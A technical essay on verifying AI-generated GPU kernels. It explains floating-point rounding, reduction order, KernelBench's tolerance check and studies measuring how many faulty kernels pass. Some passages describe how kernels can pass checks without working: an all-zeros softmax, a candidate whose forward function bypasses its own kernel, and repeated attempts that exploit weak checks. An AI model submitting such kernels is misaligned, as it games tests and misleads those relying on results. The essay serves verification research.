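# Verifying the numerical correctness of AI-generated GPU kernels and numerical code

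## Why two correct GPU kernels give different numbers

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit across many threads at once. It computes one mathematical operation or a few joined together, such as a matrix multiplication or the normalisation of a row of numbers. Training or running a neural network consists largely of launching kernels repeatedly. Writing a fast kernel can take a specialist weeks, so language models now write them, along with the training code around them. Someone then has to verify that the generated kernel computes the right thing.

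A wrong kernel often runs without crashing and returns an array of the right shape, with plausible numbers that are slightly off everywhere or badly off in a few places. But two correct kernels for the same operation also return slightly different numbers, so a difference alone doesn't show that a kernel is wrong.

### Kernels, and how a language model comes to write one

NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes how kernels run in CUDA, the company's platform for programming its GPUs. The CPU launches a kernel as a grid of blocks, each with the same number of threads, at most 1,024. Every thread runs the same code and uses its position in the grid to determine which data to process. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Threads in the same block can exchange values through shared memory, which is small, fast, and located on the chip. Larger arrays are stored in global memory,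 which is much slower. The GPU may run the blocks in any order, so a programmer cannot count on one block finishing before another starts. Because shared memory is small, a fast kernel divides its matrices into rectangular tiles that fit and processes them one after another.

*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) starts with a textbook matrix multiplication that doesn't use tiles. Each thread computes one cell of the output by multiplying the entries in a row of A by the matching entries in a column of B and adding each product to a running total, called the accumulator. The code is only about ten lines long, but it can give wrong results without raising an error. The launch code divides the number of output cells by 1,024 to get the number of blocks and drops the remainder, so with 1,500 cells it launches one block and 476 cells never receive a value.

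In CUDA C++, the programmer writes the code for a single thread, whereas in Triton, a Python-based language, the programmer writes operations on whole tiles and the compiler assigns elements to threads. Most researchers instead use PyTorch, a Python library in which a matrix multiplication is one function call. PyTorch then runs a ready-made kernel, often one from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source linear algebra library.

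Language models can be used to replace that ready-made kernel with a faster or more specialised one. *KernelBench*, a set of 250 such tasks from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, presents the task in its usual form. The model receives a short PyTorch file containing a class whose `forward` function computes, for example, `a + b`, and a function that generates random inputs. It returns a new file in which a string of CUDA code replaces the addition, and PyTorch compiles the string when the file runs. In the lab's example, the generated kernel launches blocks of 256 threads for vectors of 128 elements, and a guard (`if (idx < size)`) keeps the spare threads from writing past the end of the array. More ambitious answers fuse operations, so that one kernel does a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling without writing the intermediate results to memory. The original PyTorch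 code is the reference, the trusted implementation whose output the tester compares with that of the new kernel, the candidate.

### Number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds its leading binary digits. The exponent bits determine the range of magnitudes the format can represent, and the significand bits determine how closely spaced the representable numbers are. Programmers call the format of an array its dtype. When a result falls between two representable numbers, the hardware normally rounds it to the nearer one. The largest relative error from one such rounding is the unit roundoff, u. With p significand bits (counting the implicit leading 1), u is 2⁻ᵖ, so a rounded value equals the exact value times (1 + ε) with |ε| ≤ u, unless the number is too small to be in the normal range.

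The ranges in this table come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025). The unit roundoff follows from the number of significand bits.

| Format | Significand bits | Unit roundoff | Smallest normal value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 0.00000006 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.0005 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 65,504 |
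| bf16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.004 | 2⁻¹²⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625 | 2⁻⁶ | 448 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 57,344 |

(Some tables, NVIDIA's among them, give "epsilon" instead, the gap between 1 and the next number up. It is twice u.)

Of the two 16-bit formats, fp16 has finer spacing but overflows above 65,504, while bf16 has the range of fp32 but only two to three decimal digits of precision. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* gives the example of 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048, which are consecutive bf16 numbers. FP8 also has a more precise format, E4M3, and one with a wider range, E5M2. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, which need the wider range.

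Unlike the other formats, TF32 is never the dtype of an array in memory. It is a mode of the tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices. According to NVIDIA, the data stay in fp32 and the tensor core shortens the inputs to TF32 just before multiplying. So a kernel can have fp32 inputs, an fp32 accumulator and fp32 outputs and still multiply with the precision of fp16. Triton's matrix-multiply function, `tl.dot`, multiplies fp32 inputs this way by default on NVIDIA GPUs of the Ampere generation (2020) and later.

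### The order of additions changes the result

Floating-point addition is commutative but not associative, so regrouping a sum can change the result. In fp32, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1, because neighbouring fp32 numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart and 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. Regrouping can also change the result when the numbers are closer in size. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* gives an example with three fp32 values close to 2, 1 and 8, where the two groupings differ in the last bit even though every operation complies with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

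GPUs routinely regroup the numbers in a sum so they can add them in parallel. For example, the exact sum of 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1 is 2, but a single thread adding them from left to right in fp32 gets 1. If one thread adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, each loses its 1 to rounding and the total is 0. If one thread adds the first and third numbers and the other adds the second and fourth, the total is 2. All three methods are legitimate, and programmers choose among them for speed.

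In a real kernel, the order of additions depends on choices at three levels. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, a preprint by Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes a reduction (any operation that collapses many values into one) as a tree of additions. Each thread first adds up the elements in its own registers, the threads of a warp then combine their partial sums, and finally the warps combine theirs through shared memory. Changing the number of threads, the elements per thread or the number of warps changes the tree. In matrix multiplication, so does changing the tile shape or cutting the long dimension into pieces that separate blocks sum in parallel (split-K). Some speed settings don't affect the tree. For example, loading data further ahead of time only changes when a value arrives. But an autotuner, a program that times many configurations of one kernel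 and keeps the fastest, may search through thousands of settings, and its choice can change the order of additions even though nobody asked for that.

Two kernels can also round differently when they perform the same arithmetic in the same order. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. NVIDIA's white paper on IEEE 754 compliance includes an fp32 example in which the fused version returns 2⁻⁴⁶, the exact answer, and the separate version returns 0. Both versions comply with the standard. NVIDIA's compiler fuses by default, so which version a kernel uses may depend on a compiler flag and not be visible in the source.

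Tensor cores do not follow IEEE 754, since rounding after every multiplication and addition would take too much circuitry. The hardware aligns a group of products to their largest exponent, truncates or rounds off the bits that no longer fit, adds the whole group to the accumulator and rounds once. Khattak and Mikaitis found that for fp16 inputs the V100 (2017) takes four products at a time and its successor, the A100, takes eight, so the same program on the same data can return different bits on the two GPUs. NVIDIA does not document this behaviour in detail and describes the accumulation order and rounding as "unspecified" (quoted in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*), so Khattak and Mikaitis had to infer it from tests with specially built inputs, followed by comparisons on about ten million random ones.

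Finally, the same kernel can give different numbers for the same input. If many threads add into one memory cell with atomic operations (additions the hardware performs one at a time, in order of arrival), the order depends on scheduling and can vary from run to run.

So a test that requires identical bits will reject correct kernels. Bitwise agreement is sometimes possible. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the order in which cuBLAS adds and rebuilt its matrix multiplication in Triton. They report that every bit matches on two generations of NVIDIA hardware, apart from a bug they found in cuBLAS. But that took a long reverse-engineering effort for one family of operations, and it makes sense only if the goal is to match that library. If the goal is a new and faster kernel, requiring identical bits would rule out most of the changes that make the kernel useful.

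### An accumulator that stops counting

Small numerical differences can matter even when a kernel is free to choose the order and grouping of its operations. For example, if a loop starts with a bf16 total of zero and adds 1 to it 4,096 times, the total rises correctly to 256 and then stays there for the remaining 3,840 additions.

A loop that repeatedly adds 1 to a bf16 sum stalls at 256 because bf16 has 8 significand bits, so the next number it can represent is 258. The exact result, 257, lies halfway between the two, and the rounding rule breaks ties by choosing the number whose last significand bit is 0, which here is 256. The next addition starts from 256 again and rounds back to it. The same loop stalls at 2,048 in fp16, which has 11 significand bits, and at 16,777,216 with an fp32 accumulator.

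The loop bounds, indexing and formula in this program are all correct, but the declared format of one variable is wrong. Inputs other than a row of ones can also trigger the fault. Higham summed the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. In bf16 the total stopped changing after 65 terms, at 5.0625, and in fp16 after 513 terms, at 7.0859.

A test can easily miss this fault. The faulty loop is exact for sums of up to 256 ones. At 257, it still matches, bit for bit, a correct kernel that adds in fp32 and rounds to bf16 only when it stores the result. The two results differ from 258 onwards, by under one percent at first, and the difference grows with the length of the sum.

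*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives what seems to me the clearest available explanation of why this is a fault and a reordered sum is not. However, its approach requires testers to specify more than most projects write down.

The tester writes a precision plan that states which intermediate values the kernel rounds and to which format. A correct implementation may use any order of addition, any tiling and any combination of fused and separate multiply-adds, but it may not introduce roundings that the plan leaves out. Under a plan that specifies fp32 accumulation, the three sums of four numbers above are all correct and the bf16 accumulator is wrong. A split-K kernel that stores its partial sums in bf16 is also wrong, unless the plan includes that rounding.

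### What a check has to tell apart

The rule that decides, for a given input and output, whether the output counts as correct is the test oracle. For kernels it is nearly always a comparison with a tolerance. Writing o for an element of the candidate's output and r for the matching element of the reference, the candidate passes if

|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|

holds for every element. The absolute tolerance, atol, dominates where r is close to zero, and the relative tolerance, rtol, dominates where r is large.

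Such a rule can fail in two directions. A false alarm is a correct kernel that the check rejects. Martínez and Sorensen ran into one with the textbook multiplication described earlier: on a matrix-vector task with sums of 2²⁰ products, KernelBench rejected it with a largest difference of 53.5 from PyTorch. The kernel added from left to right and PyTorch did not. When they switched to Kahan summation, which carries the rounding error of each addition along in a second variable and feeds it back into the next, the difference fell to about 0.03. (They describe the outputs as being of order one, which is hard to square with these figures. If the inputs were uniform between 0 and 1, the outputs would lie near 262,000, where neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.03 apart. The difference of 53.5 would then be about 0.02 percent, still twice the relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴.)

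A false acceptance happens when a check passes a wrong kernel. Shi describes one from vLLM, a widely used library for serving language models. A kernel for Mamba2, a type of sequence model, read from a wrong memory offset and corrupted its outputs for certain combinations of sequences. The test allowed atol = rtol = 0.5 in most of its cases and compared only one slice of the output. The fix lowered the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01.

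Rounding differences and faults often produce errors of similar size, so a tolerance cannot always tell them apart. Martínez and Sorensen tested five machine-written Triton matrix multiplications whose only peculiarity was the TF32 default of `tl.dot`, and these needed tolerances between 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ to pass. They also tested two broken softmax kernels, one that skipped half its outputs and one that wrote every value one place too far along. On a small matrix, their largest errors were 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ respectively. The operations differ, so this is not a like-for-like comparison, but it does mean that no single tolerance can separate rounding from error across a whole set of kernels.

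### Why a silent error matters here

Rounding differences alone have visible effects on language models. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model running in bf16, whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation. Reinforcement learning is especially vulnerable because one program generates text and another scores it. If their kernels compute different probabilities for the same word, the training optimises a different objective from the one its designers specified. A faulty kernel can cause the same mismatch. The training run still finishes, but the model is somewhat worse, which has many other possible explanations.

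The Stanford lab considers kernel writing a good task for language models because a program can check each attempt and return the result, so a system can try many times. But repeated attempts can also expose weak spots in the check. If a check passes one wrong kernel in a hundred, and a system submits a hundred independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. A wrong kernel that skips part of the work may well be the fastest of those that pass, in which case the system keeps it and somebody then uses it to train the next model.

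## How KernelBench decides that a kernel is correct, and where it errs

KernelBench checks correctness with the simplest form of the tolerance rule. Much of the research on machine-written kernels uses the results of this check to rank models, and as the reward when training models to write kernels. The benchmark, which the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published a paper on in 2025, has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix product. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good kernel can fuse, and Level 3 has 50 whole neural networks.

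### From a PyTorch file to a verdict

In a task file the reference is a class named `Model`, and the candidate has to be a class named `ModelNew`. The evaluation program works through these steps:

1. It builds both classes with the same random weights.
2. It calls the task's `get_inputs` function, which fills tensors of a fixed shape with random numbers.
3. It runs both classes on those inputs.
4. It checks that the two outputs have the same shape, then applies the tolerance rule to every element.
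5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh random numbers and accepts the candidate only if every element passes in every draw.

KernelBench changes the input values between draws but keeps the input shapes fixed. For the first task, plain matrix multiplication, it tests candidates only on square matrices of size 4,096. The lab fixed the shapes to encourage kernels specialised for one shape, which can be faster than general ones. A kernel that works at only one size is therefore legitimate under the benchmark's rules, but it is faulty if someone copies it into a program that uses other sizes.

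Published accounts disagree about the number of draws. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's paper sets it at five, the UK AI Security Institute's port of the lab's code defaults to five, and Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used five when they scored the official check in *Measuring the Checker*. Martínez and Sorensen describe a single draw with a single seed, probably because the number is a parameter and they call the evaluation function directly instead of going through the benchmark's scripts. So five is the benchmark's setting, but a user who bypasses the scripts may get fewer.

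It may not matter much. The lab tested 100 generated kernels with 5 draws and again with 100. Fifty passed every draw both times, 19 returned wrong values on every draw both times, and the remaining 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. Not one kernel passed some draws and failed others. The lab took this as support for stopping at five. What it supports, I think, is narrower: more draws from the same distribution add little. If a kernel is wrong only on inputs that the generator never produces, it passes 100 draws as easily as 5, and in this experiment it would have been among the 50 that passed. (Extra runs do help with faults that come and go. A kernel that errs on one draw in ten passes five draws 59 percent of the time.)

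The tolerance has changed since the first release. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab originally set atol and rtol to 10⁻², which it called generous, so that kernels could change precision or algorithm. An output that should be 1 could be off by 0.02. The current evaluation code sets the tolerance by dtype, with 10⁻⁴ for fp32 and still 10⁻² for fp16 and bf16. Some users had already tightened it themselves. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system that writes and improves code, went from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ and explained that this matches the machine epsilon of fp16, which is actually about 10⁻³. "Correct on KernelBench" can therefore mean correct to within 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴, and a reader has to look up which tolerance a paper used.

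### What speaks for such a simple check

The check needs no separate specification, because anyone who wants to speed up an operation already has PyTorch code for it, and that code defines the right answer. Adding a task takes a few dozen lines of code. The check works the same way for CUDA, Triton or any other language because it compares only outputs. With fixed seeds, a second laboratory can repeat it. Each run takes milliseconds, so compiling the candidate usually takes longer than testing it.

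The lab also argues that random testing suits GPU kernels particularly well because their control flow is simple, so a wrong index or operator tends to spoil the output for every input, as it did for the 19 kernels above. It adds that no program can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs. That is true, but it doesn't rule out proofs for particular kernels, and Martínez and Sorensen have since produced machine-checked proofs for solutions to all 100 Level 1 tasks.

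In 2025 a coarse test was enough to separate good systems from bad ones, since most kernels failed outright. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, a system of cooperating agents, now passes all 250 tasks, according to its developers. For *RESOLVE* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write an optimised kernel for each of the 100 Level 1 tasks and retry until it passed the benchmark's tests, and it eventually passed all of them. When nearly every kernel passes, it matters more how many of the passing kernels are wrong.

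### A softmax task that accepts zeros

Softmax turns a row of numbers x₁, …, x_N into positive numbers that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N))

In KernelBench's softmax task the matrix has 4,096 rows and N = 393,216 columns, and the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Martínez and Sorensen used this task to show that a kernel can pass without computing anything. The proof takes three steps. Every x lies between 0 and 1, so every exp(x) lies between 1 and e ≈ 2.718. The denominator adds N such terms and is therefore at least N. So no output can exceed

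e / 393,216 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁶.

A kernel that fills the output with zeros has an error of |0 − yᵢ| = yᵢ at each position, which is less than a fourteenth of the absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This bound holds for every input in that range, so the kernel passes however many inputs are drawn.

Since an output of all zeros passes, almost any output of small values passes too. KernelBench accepted both of the broken softmax kernels described earlier, the one that skips half its outputs and the one that shifts them by one place. It also accepted a third, from which Martínez and Sorensen had removed a barrier, the instruction that makes the threads of a block wait for each other before reading what the others have written. Without the barrier, a thread may read the row's sum before the other threads have finished adding to it. The tolerance is especially loose for this kernel. The sum could lose about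 96 percent of its terms, making every output about 25 times too large, and the outputs would still be within 10⁻⁴ of the correct ones. NVIDIA's race detector, Racecheck, flags this kernel, but Martínez and Sorensen also saw it report races in NVIDIA's own optimised matrix multiplications, which were probably false positives.

Agents also produce such kernels without anyone planting the fault. On its blog, the start-up Wafer describes an agent-written softmax kernel that requested 256 bytes more shared memory than its AMD GPU has. The runtime launched it anyway, and the kernel read uninitialised memory and returned garbage, which passed at a tolerance of 10⁻³. Each row had 16,384 elements, so correct outputs average about 0.00006, far below the tolerance. This is a vendor's account of one incident, but the same arithmetic applies in KernelBench.

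METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped 43 tasks from its own version of KernelBench, some of them because the correct outputs were smaller than the tolerance. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* repaired a number of tasks in response, but it also enlarged most Level 1 and Level 2 tensors so that runs would last long enough to time properly. Longer rows make softmax outputs smaller. With uniform random inputs, an all-zero output is certain to pass at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ if a row has more than about 27,000 elements, and at 10⁻² if it has more than 271.

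Changing the inputs can fix this, but the change Martínez and Sorensen suggest, to numbers between 0 and 10, would still let zeros pass at this width. The denominator grows along with the numerator, so the largest output is about 10/393,216, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Standard normal inputs would catch such a kernel at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, because their long upper tail would put about six outputs per row above the tolerance, and one is enough to reject the kernel. The v0.1 announcement names the normal distribution as the default, and the example task in the 2025 paper uses it, but both audits of the check describe uniform inputs.

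### Correct matrix products that fail

The matrix-vector task shows the check erring in the other direction. The textbook kernel described earlier, which adds K = 2²⁰ products from left to right, differs from PyTorch by up to 53.5. With both factors uniform between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 and the outputs lie near 262,144, so the rule allows a difference of

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ × 262,144 ≈ 26.

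Ordinary fp32 rounding is enough to produce an error twice as large. Once the running total passes 131,072, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 1/64 apart, so each addition in effect rounds the new product to a multiple of 1/64. Products below 1/128 vanish. Other products round up, but a product of two uniform numbers is more often small than large, and on balance the total loses a little each time. Over a million additions the expected loss is about 40, with a scatter of a few units from one output to the next. A largest difference of 53.5 is therefore about what one should expect, and practically every output in the vector breaks the limit of 26, not just the worst one. (Standard normal inputs would give outputs of around a thousand and far smaller errors, so the 53.5 is itself evidence that the inputs were uniform.)

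The failure depends heavily on K, because halving K cuts the expected loss to roughly an eighth but only halves the allowance. Martínez and Sorensen could not reproduce the failure on another matrix task with a smaller K. They attributed this to chance in the random inputs, but the scaling seems a more likely reason.

Their remedy was Kahan summation. With s as the running total and c as its second variable, it computes for each new term x

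```
y = x - c
t = s + y
c = (t - s) - y
s = t
```

The variable c holds the difference between what the addition put into the total and what it should have put in, which would always be zero in exact arithmetic. Suppose s is 200,000 and x is 0.005. The addition leaves s unchanged, because 0.005 is less than half of 1/64, and c becomes −0.005. If the next term is also 0.005, y is 0.010, which rounds up to 1/64, and c then holds the excess for the following step to subtract. A compiler allowed to rearrange floating-point algebra would simplify c to zero, removing the correction.

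The Kahan result stays within about 0.03 of PyTorch's, which more or less settles that PyTorch is closer to the exact sum than the textbook kernel, though Martínez and Sorensen say this isn't clear in advance. The textbook kernel still computes the right function, and it keeps its total in fp32, as the task implies. PyTorch's order of addition is also not a standard the kernel could have followed, because different backends may use different reduction orders and accumulation precision for the same operation, according to PyTorch's documentation.

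The same allowance of 26 would also pass a kernel that summed accurately but stopped 50 products early, because its result would be only about 12.5 too low. At this length, the check therefore accepts a loop with the wrong bound while rejecting a correct one.

The five Triton matrix products that fail because of `tl.dot` are harder to classify. They fail at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and pass at 10⁻³. When Martínez and Sorensen added the option `input_precision="ieee"`, which forces full fp32 multiplication and is considerably slower, all five passed at 10⁻⁴ with no other change. The size of the error suggests that the hardware cuts off the low bits of each input instead of rounding to the nearest TF32 number. Rounding errors would mostly cancel over thousands of products because they go both ways, but cutting off bits always makes a positive number smaller. For uniform inputs, it lowers each product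 by about 0.065 percent on average, slightly less than the tolerances of 0.073 to 0.092 percent that the kernels needed.

Martínez and Sorensen regard TF32 as an equally defensible choice and count these five as false alarms. That seems right for most neural networks, but someone who needs fp32 accuracy would want the check to reject them. The task file doesn't specify which intermediate values may lose precision, so whether TF32 is allowed depends on the tolerance. TF32 passed under the old tolerance of 10⁻² but fails under the current 10⁻⁴, at least for inputs like these.

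### How many faults get through

These cases show that the check errs, but not how often. Du and colleagues set out to measure the frequency with mutation analysis, a method from the 1970s for evaluating software tests. The experimenter makes many copies of a correct program, puts one small fault into each, and counts how many of these mutants the tests detect.

Mutation needs source code, and PyTorch's kernels often come from closed libraries, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol write a plain CUDA implementation for each of 188 Level 1 and Level 2 tasks and kept only those that agreed with the reference. They then used 124 rules to change the code one place at a time, for example by turning a plus into a minus, deleting a bounds check or removing a barrier. This produced 10,303 mutants, of which 1,594 did not compile and 456 were duplicates or behaved exactly like the original.

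That left 8,253 mutants, some of which might still be harmless. Swapping the order of independent blocks, for instance, changes the code but not the result. The team therefore counted only the 7,384 mutants that had a witness, meaning a specific input on which the mutant fails while the correct kernel passes. The official check, with the tasks' own inputs, five seeds and a tolerance of 10⁻², detected 6,136 of them and missed 1,248, or 16.9 percent.

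The misses are very uneven. On the median task the check misses about 10 percent of the faults, but on some transposed convolutions and reductions it misses between 40 and 73 percent. The type of fault matters even more:

| Type of fault | Example | Mutants with a witness | Missed by the official check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | plus becomes minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | two axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
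| Semantic | ties broken the wrong way | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | bounds check deleted | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | barrier removed | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | fp16 accumulator | 271 | 78.6% |

Boundary faults go undetected because the official sizes tend to be multiples of the block size, so the code for a partly filled last block never runs. Synchronisation faults go undetected because threads often happen to finish in a harmless order. Other faults go undetected because the test inputs are all positive and below 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a kernel for the ReLU task can omit it and still pass. A numerically stable softmax subtracts the largest value in the row before exponentiating, to prevent overflow, but inputs below 1 can't cause overflow, so a kernel that omits the subtraction also passes.

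One rule, which stores results through an fp16 temporary, accounts for 183 of the 271 precision mutants and 169 of the roughly 213 that the check misses. The lab chose the tolerance of 10⁻² expressly to allow changes of precision, so it is debatable whether these count as misses. Without that rule, the check misses about half of the precision faults, and the overall miss rate drops from 16.9 to about 15 percent.

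The tolerance is the other reason for caution. Du and colleagues call 10⁻² the benchmark's own setting, but the current code uses 10⁻⁴ for fp32, which would presumably catch many more precision faults. They also measured the effect of each change in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of the benchmark that adds rescaled copies of the inputs and lowers the fp32 tolerance to 10⁻³. On a larger pool that includes whole networks, it detects 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official check, with 4.0 points coming from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. The new inputs keep the original shapes, so they cannot expose the faults in partly filled blocks.

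Simply making the inputs harsher doesn't work either, because the check can then reject correct kernels. When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result is small, but the rounding error still grows with the size of the terms. In a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 made a correct fp32 kernel fail at a tolerance of 10⁻². Du and colleagues also reconstructed a published fuzzing method whose inputs span six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They did much better with two chosen inputs per task, one from the official generator or a similar one and usually one aimed at a particular weakness. These inputs detected 98.0 percent of the faults, and 94.8 percent of faults set aside while the inputs were being chosen. The official check draws more inputs than this, so saving computation is not a good reason to keep the official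 inputs.

For whole networks, the team found a miss rate of at least 17.3 percent, which varies widely with the architecture. Among all mutants that differ in behaviour, with or without a witness, about 90 percent survive the check in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but only 11 percent do in ResNet-18, which normalises its intermediate values repeatedly. On two Level 3 tasks, the check would reject a candidate that computed the exact answer, because the official fp32 reference differs from the same code run in fp64 by more than the tolerance. It does so at 352 positions in a Mamba model whose outputs reach 10²⁰, and at 9,379 positions in a U-Net with softmax layers.

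This is a single preprint, and some of its counts are inconsistent. It gives the number of rules as 124 in the text and 120 in the appendix, next to a note to reconcile them, and the mutants in the table add up to 7,362 instead of 7,384. These discrepancies would not change the rates much. More seriously, the mutated kernels are simple and do not use tensor cores or the elaborate memory pipelines of fast kernels, and all runs used one type of GPU.

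The share of accepted kernels that are wrong is a different figure from the 16.9 percent, because it depends on how often models write faulty kernels and which faults they make. It can be estimated roughly from the lab's 100 kernels, of which 50 passed and 19 returned wrong values. If the check caught wrong kernels at the rate Du and colleagues measured, about 4 of the 50 that passed would also be wrong, or 8 percent. This assumes that models' faults resemble the injected ones, for which there is little direct evidence. Du and colleagues had a model write 60 optimised kernels and found three that were wrong: one didn't compile, one crashed and one returned wrong values. But they found these by comparing the kernels with the reference, so they would have missed any fault that the comparison can't detect.

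### Where generated kernels go wrong

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the mistakes models make. It tested five ways of generating Triton kernels on 176 tasks in 15 categories. Its correctness check is somewhat stricter than KernelBench's. The check draws standard normal inputs, then repeats the test with about one value in a thousand multiplied by 50, and it sets the tolerance by dtype. For tasks that quantise numbers (store them as small integers with a scale factor), it replaces the tolerance with three measures of overall error.

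Many kernels compiled but gave wrong results. The most successful method, an agent system called GEAK running on DeepSeek-V3.2, produced code that compiled on 68.8 percent of tasks and was correct on 30.7 percent. Code from KernelAgent, another agent system using the same model, compiled on 64.2 percent but was correct on only 10.8 percent. Newer models would no doubt do better, so the differences between categories are more informative than the totals. Averaged over four of the methods, 56 percent of the compiled kernels for elementary mathematical functions were correct, compared with 25 percent for both fused operations and matrix multiplication. All five methods failed on 72 percent of the fusion tasks. None of the 30 attempts at quantisation succeeded, although over 40 percent of the four methods' kernels compiled.

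Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of task affects correctness more than the method does. In their statistical model, task type explains 9.4 percent of the variation in correctness and method explains 3.3 percent, so most of the variation comes from neither. Their explanation is more convincing than these percentages. They argue that a model can write the kernel from a template if each output depends on a single input, but if blocks have to combine their results, every part can look right while the whole is wrong.

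One example is a kernel by GEAK that computes the mean of exp(x) over a tensor. Triton loads data in fixed-size blocks, and when the last block extends past the end of the tensor, the kernel uses a mask to fill the unused places with a chosen value. This kernel fills them with zero, the usual choice for a sum. But it exponentiates before it adds, and exp(0) is 1, so every unused place adds 1 to the total.

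Whether a test catches this fault depends on the tensor's size and the test's tolerance. With blocks of 1,024 elements, a tensor of 1,048,576 elements fills every block, and the fault has no effect. A tensor of 1,000,000 elements leaves 448 unused places in the last block, which makes the mean 0.00045 too high. For standard normal inputs the correct mean is about 1.65, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows a difference of 0.00026 and catches the fault, while 10⁻² allows 0.026 and misses it. Such faults are common; Wang and colleagues examined 352 revisions that GEAK made to its own kernels and found that 101 repaired masks. Most of these would count as boundary faults in Du and colleagues' table, and the official check misses almost a quarter of boundary faults.

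The published code appears to contain a second fault, which Wang and colleagues don't mention. Block 0 sets the output to zero, and every block adds its partial sum to that output. But the GPU may run the blocks in any order, and any sum added before block 0 writes the zero is lost. Blocks usually start roughly in order, so the kernel may well return the right total on most runs. Running the same input many times would probably catch this fault more reliably than drawing new inputs.

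## Choosing the reference to compare against

KernelBench supplies a reference with each task. Outside a benchmark, the tester has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether a kernel passes or fails. Both cases use differential testing, which means running two implementations on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. A mismatch doesn't show which implementation is wrong.

### Giving both programs the same problem

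*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for PyTorch modules. The tester gives both programs equal inputs and equal state, meaning the weights and any other stored values. After both have run, the tester compares the returned values, any changes to the inputs, and the module's state. The inputs matter because a ReLU kernel can return the right values and still overwrite the negative numbers in its input, which another part of the network may need. Shapes, dtypes, integers and the positions of NaNs and infinities must match exactly, and only finite floating-point values are allowed a tolerance.

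The candidate's own code also has to run. One of the 838 released candidates that Li and colleagues examined defines a CUDA kernel, but its `forward` function only calls PyTorch layers, so comparing its output with PyTorch's doesn't test the kernel.

It is easy to give the reference and the candidate different state by mistake. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that three correct convolution kernels showed apparent errors of 140 percent because the reference and the candidate had received different random weights. The difference between two unrelated random outputs with the same spread has √2 times that spread, or about 141 percent, so an error of this size suggests that the two programs ran with different weights or inputs.

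In that study, resetting the random seed just before building each model fixed the mismatch. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that this isn't always enough, because a restructured model may draw its random numbers in a different order. It instead copies the reference's weights into the candidate, and gives no verdict on the candidate's outputs if it can't match the weights reliably.

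### What each reference defines as correct

| Reference | What counts as correct | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch in the candidate's dtype | What the user's program returned before | Treats PyTorch's own rounding errors as the truth |
| PyTorch in fp32 | The same formula with less rounding | Accuracy depends on settings such as TF32 |
| fp64 computation | The formula, almost exactly | Slow, and leaves out roundings that users may want to keep |
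| Second library or backend | Whatever the two agree on | Another installation, and no way to tell which one is wrong |
| Existing production kernel | Current behaviour, including faults | New kernels inherit old faults |

Most kernel libraries use PyTorch in the candidate's dtype, which takes one function call.

An fp32 reference for a 16-bit candidate should start from the same rounded values as the candidate. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, round the inputs and weights to the 16-bit format, convert them back to fp32, and then run the reference. Without this rounding, the reference would use more precise inputs than the candidate received, and the resulting difference would be counted as the candidate's error.

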